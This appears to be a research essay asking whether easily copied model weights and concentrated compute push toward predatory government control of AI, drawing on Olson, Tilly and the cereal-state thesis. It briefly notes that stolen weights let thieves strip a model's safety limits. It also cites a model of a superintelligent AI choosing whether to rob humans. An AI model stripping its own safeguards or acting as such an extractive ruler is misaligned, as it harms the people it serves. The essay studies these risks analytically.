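# Do easily seized AI assets such as model weights push toward centralized predatory control?

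## The question and the terms it needs

Economists and archaeologists have long asked why states arose in some early farming regions and not in others. The usual answer is that productive land gave a surplus, which fed people who did not farm, such as rulers, soldiers and tax collectors. *The Origin of the State*, a newer paper by Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, argues that states arose where the staple was a grain, which outsiders can seize from storage, and not where it was a root that rots soon after harvest.

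Similar reasoning might apply to artificial intelligence (AI). The most capable AI models, called frontier models, are files that a thief can copy, and they run on hardware housed in a fairly small number of very large buildings. Both the files and the hardware are worth a great deal. If easily taken wealth attracts thieves, and the threat of theft drives owners to seek a protector, then a few powerful bodies, most likely governments, might come to control AI and run it for their own revenue and power. Whether the analogy holds depends on what "easily taken" means, since the phrase covers several properties on which a file and a building differ.

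### Weights and compute

Modern AI models are neural networks, which are programs that pass information through layers of connected nodes. A weight is the strength of one such connection (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). During training, developers feed the network an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The trained weights are a very long list of numbers. Anyone with that list and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

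Weights are tempting to steal because they are expensive to make but cost little to copy. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes the weights as the end product of that investment. A thief who gets them benefits from the chips, data and engineers' labour without having paid for any of it. Weights also have a less commercial value, according to the agenda, because they contain many of the limits on what a model will do for its users. Someone who has the file can remove those limits and pass on an unrestricted version.

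Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run models. It is valuable because more of it has reliably produced better models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reports that the amount of compute behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Compute also limits how much anyone can use a finished model. A single copy may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular public service needs thousands, so a thief who wants a model for his own laboratory needs far less hardware than one who wants to sell access to it.

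At the end of 2026, the two assets have partly different holders. A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. Others publish "open-weight" models that anyone can download. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimated that open-weight models were only about four months behind the best private ones in the first half of the year.

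Epoch AI estimates that five large cloud and internet companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The leading developers do not yet use most of the world's AI compute, though Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding to theirs faster than the world as a whole. Google's researchers presumably work on Google's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on other companies' machines, though Epoch AI notes that both reportedly want to invest in their own. A copy of a model's weights may therefore sit in a building that another company owns, and anyone who wants control of the model can put pressure on either the developer or that company.

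### What makes an asset easy to take

Appropriability is how easily someone other than the producer can take an asset or its yield, once or repeatedly. Mayshar and colleagues use the word for both taxation and expropriation. In innovation economics it means nearly the opposite. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, uses it for whether firms can control the knowledge that their own innovations generate. A company that cannot stop others from copying its model has weak appropriability in the innovation sense, but its model is highly appropriable in the sense that matters for state formation. Forward Future, an AI newsletter, argues that in markets where inventions are hard to protect, the returns go to whoever controls a bottleneck, such as chips. If so, weights that leak easily would make compute the more valuable target.

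A single word for all this is too vague, so it helps to ask six separate questions. Can someone who seizes the asset carry it away? Can its owner, or a thief, hide it? Can an outsider measure what it yields? Does taking it deprive the owner of it? Is it useful without other inputs? How fast does it lose value?

Model weights are far more portable than a data centre because they can be sent over a network. The building stays where it is, though its chips could go by lorry. Concealability is more ambiguous because it helps whoever hides the asset. An owner who can conceal it escapes the tax collector, and a thief who can conceal it escapes recovery and punishment. Sastry and colleagues rate the detectability of trained models as low and that of compute as high. A large AI data centre covers up to several football fields, draws as much power as tens of thousands of American households and needs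 permits before construction. Sastry and colleagues allow that some data centres could be underground or inside other industrial sites, although nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer when they wrote.

Counting matters to anyone who wants to take a regular share rather than seize assets once. An inspector can count chips, which have known specifications. Many developers also charge by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes, so a collector could measure tokens somewhat like a harvest. But an outsider who finds a data centre can't learn what is running inside unless the operator keeps records and hands them over, and most data centres mix AI with other work.

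Economists call a good rivalrous when one person's use of it prevents another's. An owner whose grain is stolen can no longer use it, and a chip running one job cannot run another at the same time. When someone copies a file, the owner still has the original but loses exclusive access to its contents. That exclusivity may be a large part of the file's commercial value, and the owner may not notice the loss for some time.

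A copy of the weights is also of little use by itself, because it needs chips to run on and people who know how to improve it. Leopold Aschenbrenner conceded in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series on the race to build advanced AI, that stealing OpenAI's GPT-4 without the recipe behind it would not do much for China. He was worried about the theft of later models that could do AI research themselves. A government that seizes a whole laboratory faces a similar problem, which jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* discusses as tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of the staff.

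Seized AI assets also decay, meaning that they lose value over time. If open-weight models are about four months behind the best private ones, something comparable to a stolen frontier model will be free to download in roughly four months. Hardware loses value as the world's total capacity grows. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* implies that an owner or conqueror who added no chips would see his share of the total halve in about seven months and fall below a third of its original level within a year. Fast decay makes a single seizure worth less and favours takers who can seize assets repeatedly.

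### Three ways of taking

A taker can steal an asset once, regularly take a share of what it produces, or dictate how its holder uses it. Each depends on different properties of the asset.

Theft works best on things that are easy to move and then hide, and model weights fit that description well. A rival can even copy some of a model's capability without access to its weights, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Bengio and colleagues describe distillation as cheap and effective, but say it always needs an existing stronger model to learn from.

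A recurring levy depends on almost the opposite conditions, because the producer has to stay within reach, keep producing, and have output that the collector can count. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for one such levy, on the tokens that AI systems process. A levy also gives the collector a reason to keep other thieves away, since they reduce what can be collected the next year. The economist Mancur Olson used this incentive to distinguish roving bandits, who plunder once and move on, from stationary bandits, who stay, exclude rivals and take a regular share.

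Command means directing what an asset's holder does without taking the asset or, necessarily, any money. A government might order a developer to serve one customer, drop another or delay a release, while the developer keeps both the file and the income. To do this, the government must be able to find the holder and penalize refusal. Compute gives it leverage because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, whoever physically possesses the chips can cut a user off from the network or the power supply. The government has very little leverage over published weights, since copies go on circulating after the publisher deletes the original.

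An asset can be easy to steal and hard to tax. Private model weights seem to be such an asset if we consider only the file. But once a developer uses the weights to sell a service from known data centres, a tax office can see the revenue about as easily as any other large company's.

### Centralization and predatory control

Centralization means that control over an asset passes from many holders to one or a few. Control is predatory when the controllers use it mainly to extract revenue or obedience for themselves, with few limits set by the people they extract it from. Neither implies the other, though writers on AI and power often move from one to the other without saying so.

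A country could place all its frontier models under a single agency that answers to courts, a legislature and voters. Control would then be highly centralized, but it would be predatory only if those checks failed. Control could also be predatory without being centralized, for example if a dozen governments or armed groups each extorted the owners of data centres within their reach and nobody controlled the industry as a whole.

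The number of controllers also does not fully determine how much each one takes. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models an AI far stronger than people that chooses between trading with them and robbing them. If people can flee to a rival AI, competition limits how much each AI takes. If a single AI has them trapped, it still leaves them part of their output, provided it is patient, because what it can take later depends on what they keep producing. People still fare worse under a single AI than under competing ones.

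### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument from easy taking to predatory control runs as follows.

1. The asset is valuable and easy to take. Measurements bear on this: how long a copy of the weights takes to leave a network, how many data centres matter and how visible they are, how quickly either asset loses value.
2. Takers therefore come. For weights, the evidence is the record of thefts, leaks and distillation. For compute, it is the record of levies, seizures and attacks.
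3. Owners need a protector, because they cannot defend the asset alone at a bearable cost. Security assessments of what companies can and cannot withstand are the main evidence.
4. The protector gains a monopoly of force over the asset. Natural experiments with armed groups around mines and farms show when this happens, and the recent conduct of governments towards AI companies shows how far it has gone.
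5. The protector can then extract. Statistics on early societies test whether easily taken wealth went with stronger rulers, and tax and contract terms show what protectors of AI demand in return.

Researchers can use formal models to specify the conditions under which each step leads to the next. Those conditions may fail to hold at any step. For example, companies may turn out to be able to guard their own weights, or a protector may face laws that it cannot ignore.

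The argument could also fail because a government takes control of frontier AI for the military power, or out of fear of a disaster, even though nobody has ever stolen a model. The outcome would look like the one in the fourth step, but ease of theft would have played no part in it. Evidence of growing state control therefore supports the argument only if it also shows that exposure to takers, or at least the fear of them, brought the protector in.

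### Who has argued this before

No published work appears to make the whole argument about AI assets. Its five steps combine two literatures that have developed separately, the economics of how states form and research on AI security and compute.

Aschenbrenner comes closest to making this argument. He describes a model as a large file on a server and says a private company probably cannot protect it from a determined Chinese intelligence effort. He cites an unnamed security expert who thinks even a crash programme by the companies would likely fail. In *The Project*, a later chapter of the same series, he concludes that security alone is almost enough to require a government project, with the leading laboratories merging more or less "voluntarily". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) relies on a similar finding by the research organisation RAND, that companies may be unable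 to stop theft by well-resourced states without government help. Aschenbrenner argues that the need for protection leads to government control, but he does not expect that control to become predatory. He expects the constitution, the courts and the habits of a professional military to restrain an AI project as they have restrained the control of nuclear weapons. He does not use a theory of state formation to reach this forecast.

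Other writers start from the power of the state. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* responds to an early 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War by arguing from the principle that a nation-state must hold a monopoly on the use of force. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* approaches the same dispute through states' ability to coerce. This reasoning doesn't require thieves, because a state's interest in a powerful technology is enough motive for it to seek control.

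The closest related argument about extraction comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), which reasons that a state whose taxes come from AI profits would depend less on its citizens' work and so have less reason to invest in them. It compares such a state to rentier states, which live largely on income from resources such as oil. The token-tax paper accepts the comparison but still supports the tax, provided that legislatures pass it while governments still need their voters. The same tax can therefore be a safeguard or a means of predation, depending on who can hold the collector to account.

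Thompson applies Olson's theory of predatory rulers to AI, but he treats the AI as the ruler and human output as the thing taken. If the AI is instead the thing taken, a new ruler does not have to emerge to seize it. The first grain farmers had no state over them, but AI developers already live under governments with armies, tax offices and courts. The open question is whether AI's exposure to theft extends the power of these existing rulers, and whether the limits on that power grow with it.

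## Theory: when a thing worth stealing produces a ruler

When something valuable is easy to steal, thieves may take so much that people stop producing it, the owners may guard it together, or a single armed protector may emerge as ruler. Economists and historical sociologists have tried to explain when such a protector emerges and how much he can charge. They wrote about farmers, merchants and kings, and several of their assumptions apply poorly to computer files.

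### Bandits who settle down

In the 1920s, warlords ruled much of China. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for using his army against bandits, including the sizeable roving force led by White Wolf. Most people in Feng's domain apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he took from them year after year and the bandits soon moved on. Olson (1993) set out to explain this preference in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*.

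A roving bandit takes whatever he finds, since anything he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect this produce little, so there is soon little to steal. A bandit who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out can do better by taking only part of what people produce. People then have a reason to plant, save and invest, and he collects more in the long run. He also gains by keeping the peace and providing other public goods that raise taxable output. If he collects a third of any rise in income, he will keep spending on these goods until the last dollar adds only three dollars to national income, because his share of that is the dollar he spent.

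The ruler does this only out of self-interest, which also leads him to set the tax rate that brings in the most revenue. Above that rate, people produce so much less that his takings fall. Olson nevertheless thought the phrase "predatory state" misleading. He compared such a ruler to a rancher who guards and waters his cattle for his own profit, not to a wolf. People can still be better off under such a ruler than under many passing thieves.

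Olson also explained why large populations do not just agree to protect themselves. In a society of a million, someone who contributes to the common defence bears the whole burden of his contribution and gets about a millionth of the benefit. In a band of 50 or 100 people, each family's share is large enough to make contributing worthwhile, and such groups normally keep order by agreement. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so it is more like the band. By Olson's logic, they could pay for common defences without a ruler, unless each gains so much from a rival's losses that it would rather leave the rival exposed.

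In Olson's account, a voting majority taxes less than an autocrat because it earns some of the income that taxes destroy. Suppose the revenue-maximising rate is one-third, and the majority earns a third of national income in the market. At that rate, the last dollar of tax shrinks national income by three dollars. The autocrat loses a third of that, one dollar, in tax revenue and breaks even. The majority also loses a dollar of its own earnings, so it prefers a lower rate. This restraint depends on the majority's stake in whatever it taxes. Voters who earn nothing from AI companies would have little such reason to tax them lightly, though they might lose something as users.

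Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit as close to a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. Olson recognised that rulers want military power, prestige and larger domains, but treated these as things they buy with tax revenue. A government that wants AI for its armed forces may accept less revenue in exchange for control, and concern for revenue then no longer restrains it. Even where armed groups behave like Olson's bandits, their subjects may not gain. *On the origins of the state* (Sanchez de la Sierra, 2017) found that households in eastern Congo clearly benefited from mineral booms only under local popular militias, not under stationary bandits from outside.

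### The protector who is also the threat

Olson's bandit protects people from other bandits, but the sociologist Charles Tilly was more interested in cases where the protector is himself the danger. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1985) defines a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for its reduction. A legitimate protector supplies a shield that people need and has little control over the danger. Tilly argues that many governments are racketeers by this definition, because they invent or provoke foreign threats and because their own taxes and repression are often the largest danger their citizens face. He warns that his essay offers few illustrations and no real evidence, so it is better read as an untested interpretation of European history.

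Tilly analyses the price of protection using the work of the economic historian Frederic Lane. If a prince spends 50 million pounds on the force he needs to hold off enemies and control his subjects, and collects 75 million in taxes, the difference of 25 million is tribute. A merchant who pays 10 pounds of those taxes still has a 5-pound advantage if his foreign competitors pay their own princes 15 for the same access to markets. Lane called this advantage a protection rent. In his account, governments can also create such rents on purpose by attacking their merchants' competitors. An AI developer might likewise accept heavy charges from a government that does more damage to the developer's foreign rivals, even if nobody has tried to steal the developer's weights.

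Governments with the same monopoly of force can take different amounts of tribute, depending on who controls them. Lane expected citizens who truly owned their government to keep both the costs of protection and the tribute low. A self-interested monarch would maximise tribute. Officials who owned the government, as in a military junta, would do the same and also raise their own wages.

Tilly describes the growth of European states as a by-product of war. A lord who fought successfully needed men, food and money, and to get them he built tax agencies, courts and police, which in turn helped him subdue his local rivals. The size of this apparatus depended partly on what he taxed. Taxes on trade were cheaper to collect than taxes on land, especially where large flows passed an easily controlled checkpoint. Denmark, at the entrance to the Baltic, profited from customs for this reason. A few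 very large data centres resemble the Danish straits more than scattered fields, so a government could probably tax or control them with a small staff.

The people who paid for all this also shaped the result. Where ordinary people resisted vigorously, rulers conceded rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal. In Venice and Holland, where protection outweighed war making and extraction, oligarchies of the protected classes tended to dominate politics. AI companies might similarly end up steering the government that protects them if it needs their capital and expertise, which would benefit the companies but not necessarily anyone else.

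### Why a ruler needs cereals

Olson and Tilly explain how a protector behaves once there is something to tax, but not why one valuable crop supports a ruler while another, just as valuable, does not. Mayshar and colleagues answer this by looking at what else farmers could grow. In their model, thieves and tax collectors can take cereals but not tubers.

The most a ruler can tax a farmer who can switch from cereals to tubers depends on how much more food the cereals yield, not on total output. A simplified example, which leaves out thieves and assumes that collecting taxes costs nothing, shows why. Suppose a farmer's land can produce 10 units of food as cereals or 8 as tubers. If the ruler takes more than 2 units of the cereals, the farmer has less than 8 left, so he switches to tubers and the ruler gets nothing. On better land that produces 20 units of cereals or 18 of tubers, the farmer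 grows twice as much cereal, but the ruler can still take only 2. If the land instead produces 10 units of cereals or 5 of tubers, the ruler can take 5, although the cereal harvest is no larger than in the first case.

The full model is in the paper's online appendix, *Cereals vs. Roots and Tubers* (2019), and Mayshar, Moav and colleagues (2016), in *Cereals, Appropriability and Hierarchy*, give an earlier version. It adds bandits, paid tax collectors and the cost of an army. Cereals yield 1 unit and tubers yield 1 − δ, so δ is the advantage of cereals. A farmer plants a share β of his land with cereals and expects to lose a fraction τ of them, which gives him an income of

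(1 − δ) + β(δ − τ).

He therefore grows only cereals if the expected loss is smaller than δ, and only tubers if it is larger.

Under anarchy, people who do not farm can either forage for a fixed income or rob farmers. Each additional bandit raises the total share stolen by less than the one before, since bandits increasingly raid the same farms. People keep turning to banditry until the average bandit earns no more than a forager. When the advantage of cereals is small, farmers respond to the theft by planting more tubers, until bandits take a fraction δ of the remaining cereals. Farmers then have an income of 1 − δ, just as if cereals did not exist. When the advantage is large, farmers grow only cereals and put up with the theft.

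Under hierarchy, an elite can take cereals as effectively as the bandits and pays its tax collectors what they could earn by foraging. Unlike the bandits, it can commit in advance to a tax rate, and it pays a fixed cost for enough force to deter them all. It never sets the tax above δ, because farmers would then switch to tubers. It also stops hiring when one more collector would bring in only his own wage. Unrestrained bandits keep arriving until the average bandit earns that wage. By then they outnumber the collectors the elite would hire, so they take more than the elite would choose to.

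The table below applies an example formula from Mayshar and colleagues, in which the share taken rises with the square root of the number of takers. The illustrative numbers assume that cereals yield 100 units, that deterring bandits requires 5 units per farmer, and that bandits would take 40% of the harvest if farmers grew only cereals, which makes the elite's preferred tax 20%.

| Tuber yield | Farmer's income under bandits | Farmer's income under the elite | Elite's profit per farmer |
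|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | No state can cover its costs | None |
| 85 | 85 | 85 | 4.4 |
| 70 | 70 | 80 | 5 |
| 50 | 60 | 80 | 5 |

When tubers yield 95, the elite can take at most 5 units from each farmer. After paying its collectors, it cannot afford the army, however fertile the land is. With these numbers, a state is possible only if cereals have an advantage of at least about 6%.

Farmers never do worse under the elite than under bandits. When tubers yield 85, farmers have the same income either way, and the elite keeps the whole gain from ending anarchy. Farmers gain only when cereals have a larger advantage, because the elite then taxes them at a lower rate than bandits would rob them. With collection costs like those in the table, the ruler in the simplified example, who faces yields of 10 and 5, would stop at a tax of 2 per farmer, because collecting more would cost him more than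 it brought in.

Farmers have protected their food by growing crops that soldiers and thieves are less likely to take. During the Dutch wars of 1557 to 1609, villagers along the Spanish army's route left their potatoes in the ground and dug them up only as they needed them. Foraging soldiers did not bother to dig when there was grain in the barns. In Malawi, some women grow bitter, toxic cassava because thieves prefer the sweet kind, although the bitter kind takes much more work to process.

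Two features of the theory matter for any comparison with AI. First, Mayshar and colleagues do not think their main thesis depends on bandits, and their statistical tests provide no evidence about bandits. A taxable asset may be enough to support a ruler even if nobody else is trying to steal it. Second, a state that could pay for itself may still fail to appear, because someone has to organise it. They suggest this could explain why the first states in the Fertile Crescent appeared several thousand years after cereal farming began there.

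The third concerns productivity. In a separate model in the same appendix, easier taking and higher productivity both raise the share of income that goes to tax when the population is fixed. Productivity has this effect because people with more to spare are assumed to resist taxation less. The effect disappears only if the population grows until nobody has anything to spare. AI companies do not multiply in this way, although new competitors may gradually erode their profits. High profits alone might therefore lead to heavier taxes on AI, even if the companies' exit options stay the same.

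### When the thief leaves the original behind

When a thief copies a developer's weights, the developer keeps the model but loses part of its lead over competitors. Suppose a lead is worth $1 billion a month in extra profit and would normally last six months. If a competitor steals the weights and cuts the lead to two months, the developer loses $4 billion. If the theft were otherwise certain, the developer would pay up to $4 billion for protection that was sure to prevent it. If the chance of theft were one in four, that protection would be worth about $1 billion, or somewhat more to a company that could not easily survive the loss. The figures depend heavily on how long leads last. If the lead were only four months, roughly Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between private and open-weight models, a theft that cut it to two would cost $2 billion.

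These amounts are ceilings. If the company could get the same security from its own guards and engineers for $1 billion, an outside protector could not charge more than that without using force.

The owner may also lose much less from a theft than the government does. A foreign intelligence service that copies a model and uses it in secret does not take away any customers, so the developer has little commercial reason to pay for protection against it, though its government may be far more worried. Farmers themselves want their grain protected, but the demand for protecting models could come mainly from the government, which might insist on protecting the company and then charge it for the service. Lane described governments of this sort as selling protection whether people want it or not.

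Copying changes the behaviour of thieves as well. Grain bandits compete for the same harvest, which limits their number. Any number of thieves can each take a complete copy of a file, though each copy is worth less as more people have it. Once somebody publishes the weights, nobody needs to steal them and nobody will pay to protect them. Partial protection may therefore be almost useless. Guards who stop nine out of ten grain raids save most of the harvest, but stopping nine out of ten attempts to copy a file may save nothing if the tenth thief puts it online.

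Olson's ruler holds back from taking everything because he wants a harvest to tax next year. But a government that copies a developer's weights can use the model while the developer goes on earning taxable income from it, as long as the government's copy doesn't leak or compete for customers. The government would still depend on the company for the next model, so it would have reason not to ruin it. That still gives it less reason to leave the weights alone than Olson's ruler has to leave farmers their seed corn.

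### What an AI company could plant instead

An AI company might have several ways to avoid a ruler's demands, as a farmer could by planting tubers, but each would leave it worse off. As with the farmer, that loss limits how much the ruler can take. If a developer expected profits of $10 billion a year at home and $7 billion after moving abroad, its government could take up to $3 billion a year before the company left.

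Moving abroad is the oldest way to escape a ruler. Mayshar and colleagues discuss the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's argument that states could not form in the Amazon because defeated villagers could flee and live about as well elsewhere, whereas mountains, desert and sea trapped villagers in Peru. They are not convinced, because states arose among the Maya, who grew maize in open lowlands they could have fled. A developer could send its weights abroad and persuade some of its staff to follow, but it would need a host country with enough chips and electricity. The move would not protect the weights from thieves, and it might only replace one ruler with another, since the host government would also have an interest in AI.

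A developer could also publish its weights. This leaves thieves nothing to steal and makes it hard for any government to control how people use the model, but the developer gives up its lead at once. In the example above, publishing would cost the developer $6 billion and theft would cost it $4 billion, so fear of theft alone would not justify publishing. Publishing makes more sense for a company that earns its money in other ways or has little lead to lose. The company would still be taxable if it ran the model for customers in its own data centres.

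The least dramatic option is to stay behind the frontier. A company that only matches the free models has little worth stealing and avoids the cost of frontier training, but it gives up the higher prices it could charge for the best models. If many companies did this, progress would slow, much as farmers in the theoretical model produce less food when bandits drive them to grow tubers. Outsiders might struggle to tell a company that holds back for fear of theft from one that has fallen behind.

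None of these exits works as well as leaving potatoes in the ground, where neither a thief nor a tax collector could easily take them. In the cereal model, the two are equally able to take the crop. With AI, the thief mainly wants the weights, while the tax collector mainly wants a share of the income from known data centres. Mayshar and colleagues argued that cereals created both the need for protection and the means of paying for it. With AI, the need comes mainly from the weights and the means come mainly from the business around them. Exchanging taxes for protection can still work when one company owns both. It works less well if the government taxes a cloud company that has no frontier weights to lose, because that company would be paying for someone else's protection.

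### Promises, rivals and protection that fails

In the model, the ruler keeps his word about taxes, has no competitors and can stop every thief. Real rulers often fall short in all three respects.

Olson doubted that an autocrat's promises could ever be fully credible, because no court in the country can overrule him. A ruler who expects to be gone within a year gains by seizing any asset that is worth more than the tax it would yield in that time. Olson thought there were almost countless historical examples of rulers with short horizons confiscating property, leaving debts unpaid and debasing the coinage.

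In the cereal model, the elite can lose more than farmers do when farmers expect it to raise taxes after planting. In the table's row where tubers yield 85, an elite that set its tax only after planting would want to raise the rate from 15% to 20%. Farmers who foresaw this would put a quarter of their land into tubers, which would make 15% the elite's best choice. The farmers' income would still be 85, but the elite's profit would fall from 4.4 to 0.6. If tubers yielded 90, the elite would survive only if it could commit to a tax rate before planting.

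AI companies are less well placed than these farmers, who can change crops at the next planting. A developer that has already paid for a data centre or a long training run cannot get the money back when a government changes the terms, and can only refuse to make the next investment.

The short life of AI models may make a government's promise not to seize them somewhat easier to believe. Suppose a model earns $9 billion in the year before it becomes obsolete, and the government takes a third. Seizing the model would bring in at most $9 billion, once, while taxing it and its successors would bring in $3 billion a year. If a seizure would deter the developer from building successors, a government that expected to last more than three years would do better to keep taxing. A mine that earned $9 billion every year for decades would be much more tempting to seize. This reasoning fails if the government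 believes that one particular model will decide a war or do AI research by itself, because seizing that model could then seem worth more than any number of future tax payments.

The assumption of a single ruler matters because producers can be better or worse off under several. The farmer in the earlier example can grow 10 units of cereals or 8 of tubers. If two rulers would each take 15% of his cereals, he would keep only 7 units, so he plants tubers and both rulers get nothing. If the rulers hold separate territories and he can move between them, they have to compete for him and may both take less. An American developer with a data centre in another country could be in either position, depending on whether both governments can tax the same income and how easily the developer can leave.

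Lane thought that competition in the use of force tends to end in monopoly, because fighting rivals raises costs and larger forces are more efficient. Tilly's history suggests that this can take a long time. Kings hired bandits, and lords sheltered them. Cardinal Richelieu, the French king's chief minister, was proclaiming a royal monopoly of force by the later 1620s, but the monopoly took about another half-century to become real. AI developers' governments hold such a monopoly at home, but it doesn't extend to thieves who work from another country, and no higher authority can stop them.

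The model also assumes that protection works, since its elite pays a fixed cost and deters every bandit. But someone who steals weights may be an employee or may work for a foreign government that denies involvement, and the developer's own government may not find out in time to respond. If that government's help raised the chance of keeping the full six-month lead by only ten percentage points, it would be worth $400 million to the company, not $4 billion. The company would not willingly pay more than that. But a government with enough force doesn't need the company's consent, and Tilly's racketeers keep collecting whether or not they provide anything in return. If protection fails, the company therefore loses its reason to consent to the levy but may still have to pay it.

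### When the innovator is the one who takes

So far the AI company has been the farmer, and thieves and governments have been the takers. Beraja and Yuchtman (2026), in *Growth at the Resource Frontier*, study innovators who are takers themselves. They argue that new technology often makes a resource valuable before anyone has settled who owns it. Innovators use it without asking, hoping for very large profits, and courts or regulators decide who owns it afterwards, often in the innovators' favour.

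AI is one of Beraja and Yuchtman's main cases. Developers trained language models on huge amounts of online text, which nobody had thought of as a valuable input for training, and then defended the practice as fair use. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors, while the cases against OpenAI were still unsettled when Beraja and Yuchtman wrote in July 2026. They find the same pattern in digital advertising, which relies on users' data, and in the early oil industry, where drillers pumped oil from under their neighbours' land and American courts let them keep it.

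In the cereal model, theft drives farmers to a worse crop and reduces output, but Beraja and Yuchtman argue that the prospect of taking something can also motivate innovation. By their rough calculation, more than two-thirds of operating earnings in digital advertising come from targeting that depends on user data, and about two-thirds of broadcasters' earnings come from radio frequencies they received for free. They give no such estimate for the text used to train AI models, so it is unclear how much of the developers' profit comes from it.

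The argument excludes ordinary ideas. When nobody can keep others from using an idea, taking it brings no special profit and causes no conflict, any more than using sunlight does. Secret model weights are easy to copy, but their owner can still exclude other people, which makes them worth stealing and protecting. Published weights are more like ordinary ideas, and a ruler who wanted to profit from them would have to charge for the chips that run them.

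Unclear ownership also gives governments power over an industry even without a threat of theft. In the 1920s, American radio stations took frequencies by broadcasting on them, and their signals collided. An Illinois court gave priority to the station that had used a frequency first, but the Radio Act of 1927 gave a federal commission the power to allocate frequencies. Existing broadcasters got valuable licences for free and protection from new competitors. According to the economist Thomas Hazlett, whom Beraja and Yuchtman quote, politicians and regulators shared in the gains because broadcasters needed their approval to get and renew a licence. AI developers whose right to their training data is still in dispute have a similar reason to stay on good terms with the government.

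The innovator does not always win such disputes. In the 1880s, electric companies in New York strung their wires over the streets without a clear right to. After a court lifted an injunction in 1889, the city cut down thousands of feet of dangerous wire, and electric lighting declined for a time.

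## Statistics on early societies: cereals, tubers and hierarchy

The idea that farming produced rulers by producing a surplus goes back to Adam Smith and earlier writers. If it is right, regions with better land should have developed stronger states. In *Against the Grain*, Scott (2017) pointed out that almost all the classical states lived on grain, a pattern that good land does not explain. "History records no cassava states," he wrote, nor any that lived on yams, taro or sweet potatoes.

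Scott did not dispute that the surplus came first, but Mayshar and colleagues argue that it resulted from taxation. In their account, extra food before modern times mostly led to population growth. Hunter-gatherers also became more productive over the millennia, and their populations grew, but they had no kings. A tax collector who can reach a granary doesn't need an existing surplus. When he takes part of the grain, the farming population shrinks, and the remaining farmers each have more land and produce more, eventually enough to feed both themselves and him.

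### Why grain is easier to confiscate than cassava

A cereal crop ripens all at once, so farmers have to harvest it within a short period and store it for the rest of the year. A tax collector who arrives after the harvest finds months of food in one place. The grain is dry, keeps well, and holds a lot of energy for its weight, so it is worth carting to a distant capital.

Cassava is a perennial root that farmers can dig up at any time of year, so most of a family's food supply is still in the ground when a tax collector comes. Whatever he digs up soon rots. Roots and tubers are also about 70% water, which makes them heavy to transport for the food they provide. He could therefore hardly supply an army or a court with what he seized.

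### Crops and chiefs in 1,248 societies

The largest body of evidence comes from the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database of pre-industrial societies that the anthropologist George Murdock published in 1967. Mayshar and colleagues use 1,248 of its entries, 952 of them in the main regressions. About 69% of the original entries describe a society as it was in the first half of the twentieth century, and only 3% describe one before 1800. The *Atlas* also over-represents isolated peoples with little hierarchy, especially in North America and Africa.

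The measure of hierarchy is the number of layers of political authority above the local community, on a five-point scale from none through small and large chiefdoms to states and large states. In a plain comparison, societies that live mainly on cereals score 0.70 points higher than the others.

However, rulers may have pushed their subjects into growing grain, in which case the hierarchy would explain the crop. Mayshar and colleagues therefore predict each society's main crop from its climate, which no ruler could choose, and then compare hierarchy across the predicted crops. They base the prediction on the gap in potential calories per hectare between the best cereal and the best root or tuber. The yield estimates come from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and assume farming with rain and simple tools. When the gap widens by one standard deviation in favor of cereals, a society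 becomes about 20 percentage points more likely to live on them.

By this method, growing cereals adds 1.17 steps, enough to take a society with no authority above the village to a small chiefdom. Mistakes in recording crops may partly explain why this estimate is higher than the plain comparison's 0.70, since they lower the plain comparison's result. The 1.17 estimate applies only to societies whose choice of crop depends on relative yields, which excludes, for example, remote islands where people grew whatever was available.

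Land productivity, measured as the calories from the best available crop, is associated with hierarchy when Mayshar and colleagues test it alone. When they add the cereal advantage to the same regression, the effect of productivity disappears, while a one-standard-deviation rise in the cereal advantage still raises hierarchy by 0.27 steps. This is the main statistical case against the surplus theory. But the two measures have a correlation of nearly 0.8, because land that is very good for cereals is usually productive overall, so separating their effects depends on the minority of places where they diverge.

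The method also requires that climate affects hierarchy only through the choice of crop. Tropical climates favour tubers, but they also bring diseases that might hold back political institutions regardless of the crop. Mayshar and colleagues control for rainfall, temperature, terrain, isolation, the potential for irrigation and the use of animals, among other things. With all the controls included, the estimate falls to about 0.80 steps and remains statistically significant.

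Mayshar and colleagues use a smaller sample to measure how much the people at the top took, which a count of political layers doesn't show. Other researchers had graded the burden of tribute and taxes in this sample as zero for none, one for sporadic or light, and two for regular or burdensome. Growing cereals raises the grade by about one, which is large when the average is 1.09. Land productivity again has no visible effect.

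The tax results are the cereal statistics most relevant to predatory control, but also the weakest. Only 56 societies have the necessary data. The version that relates the tax grade directly to the cereal advantage loses statistical significance after controls for continent. The version that predicts crops from climate remains significant after those controls, but Mayshar and colleagues advise taking the tax results "with a grain of salt". The grades are also a poor measure of predation, since a regular but modest tax can score as high as a very heavy one.

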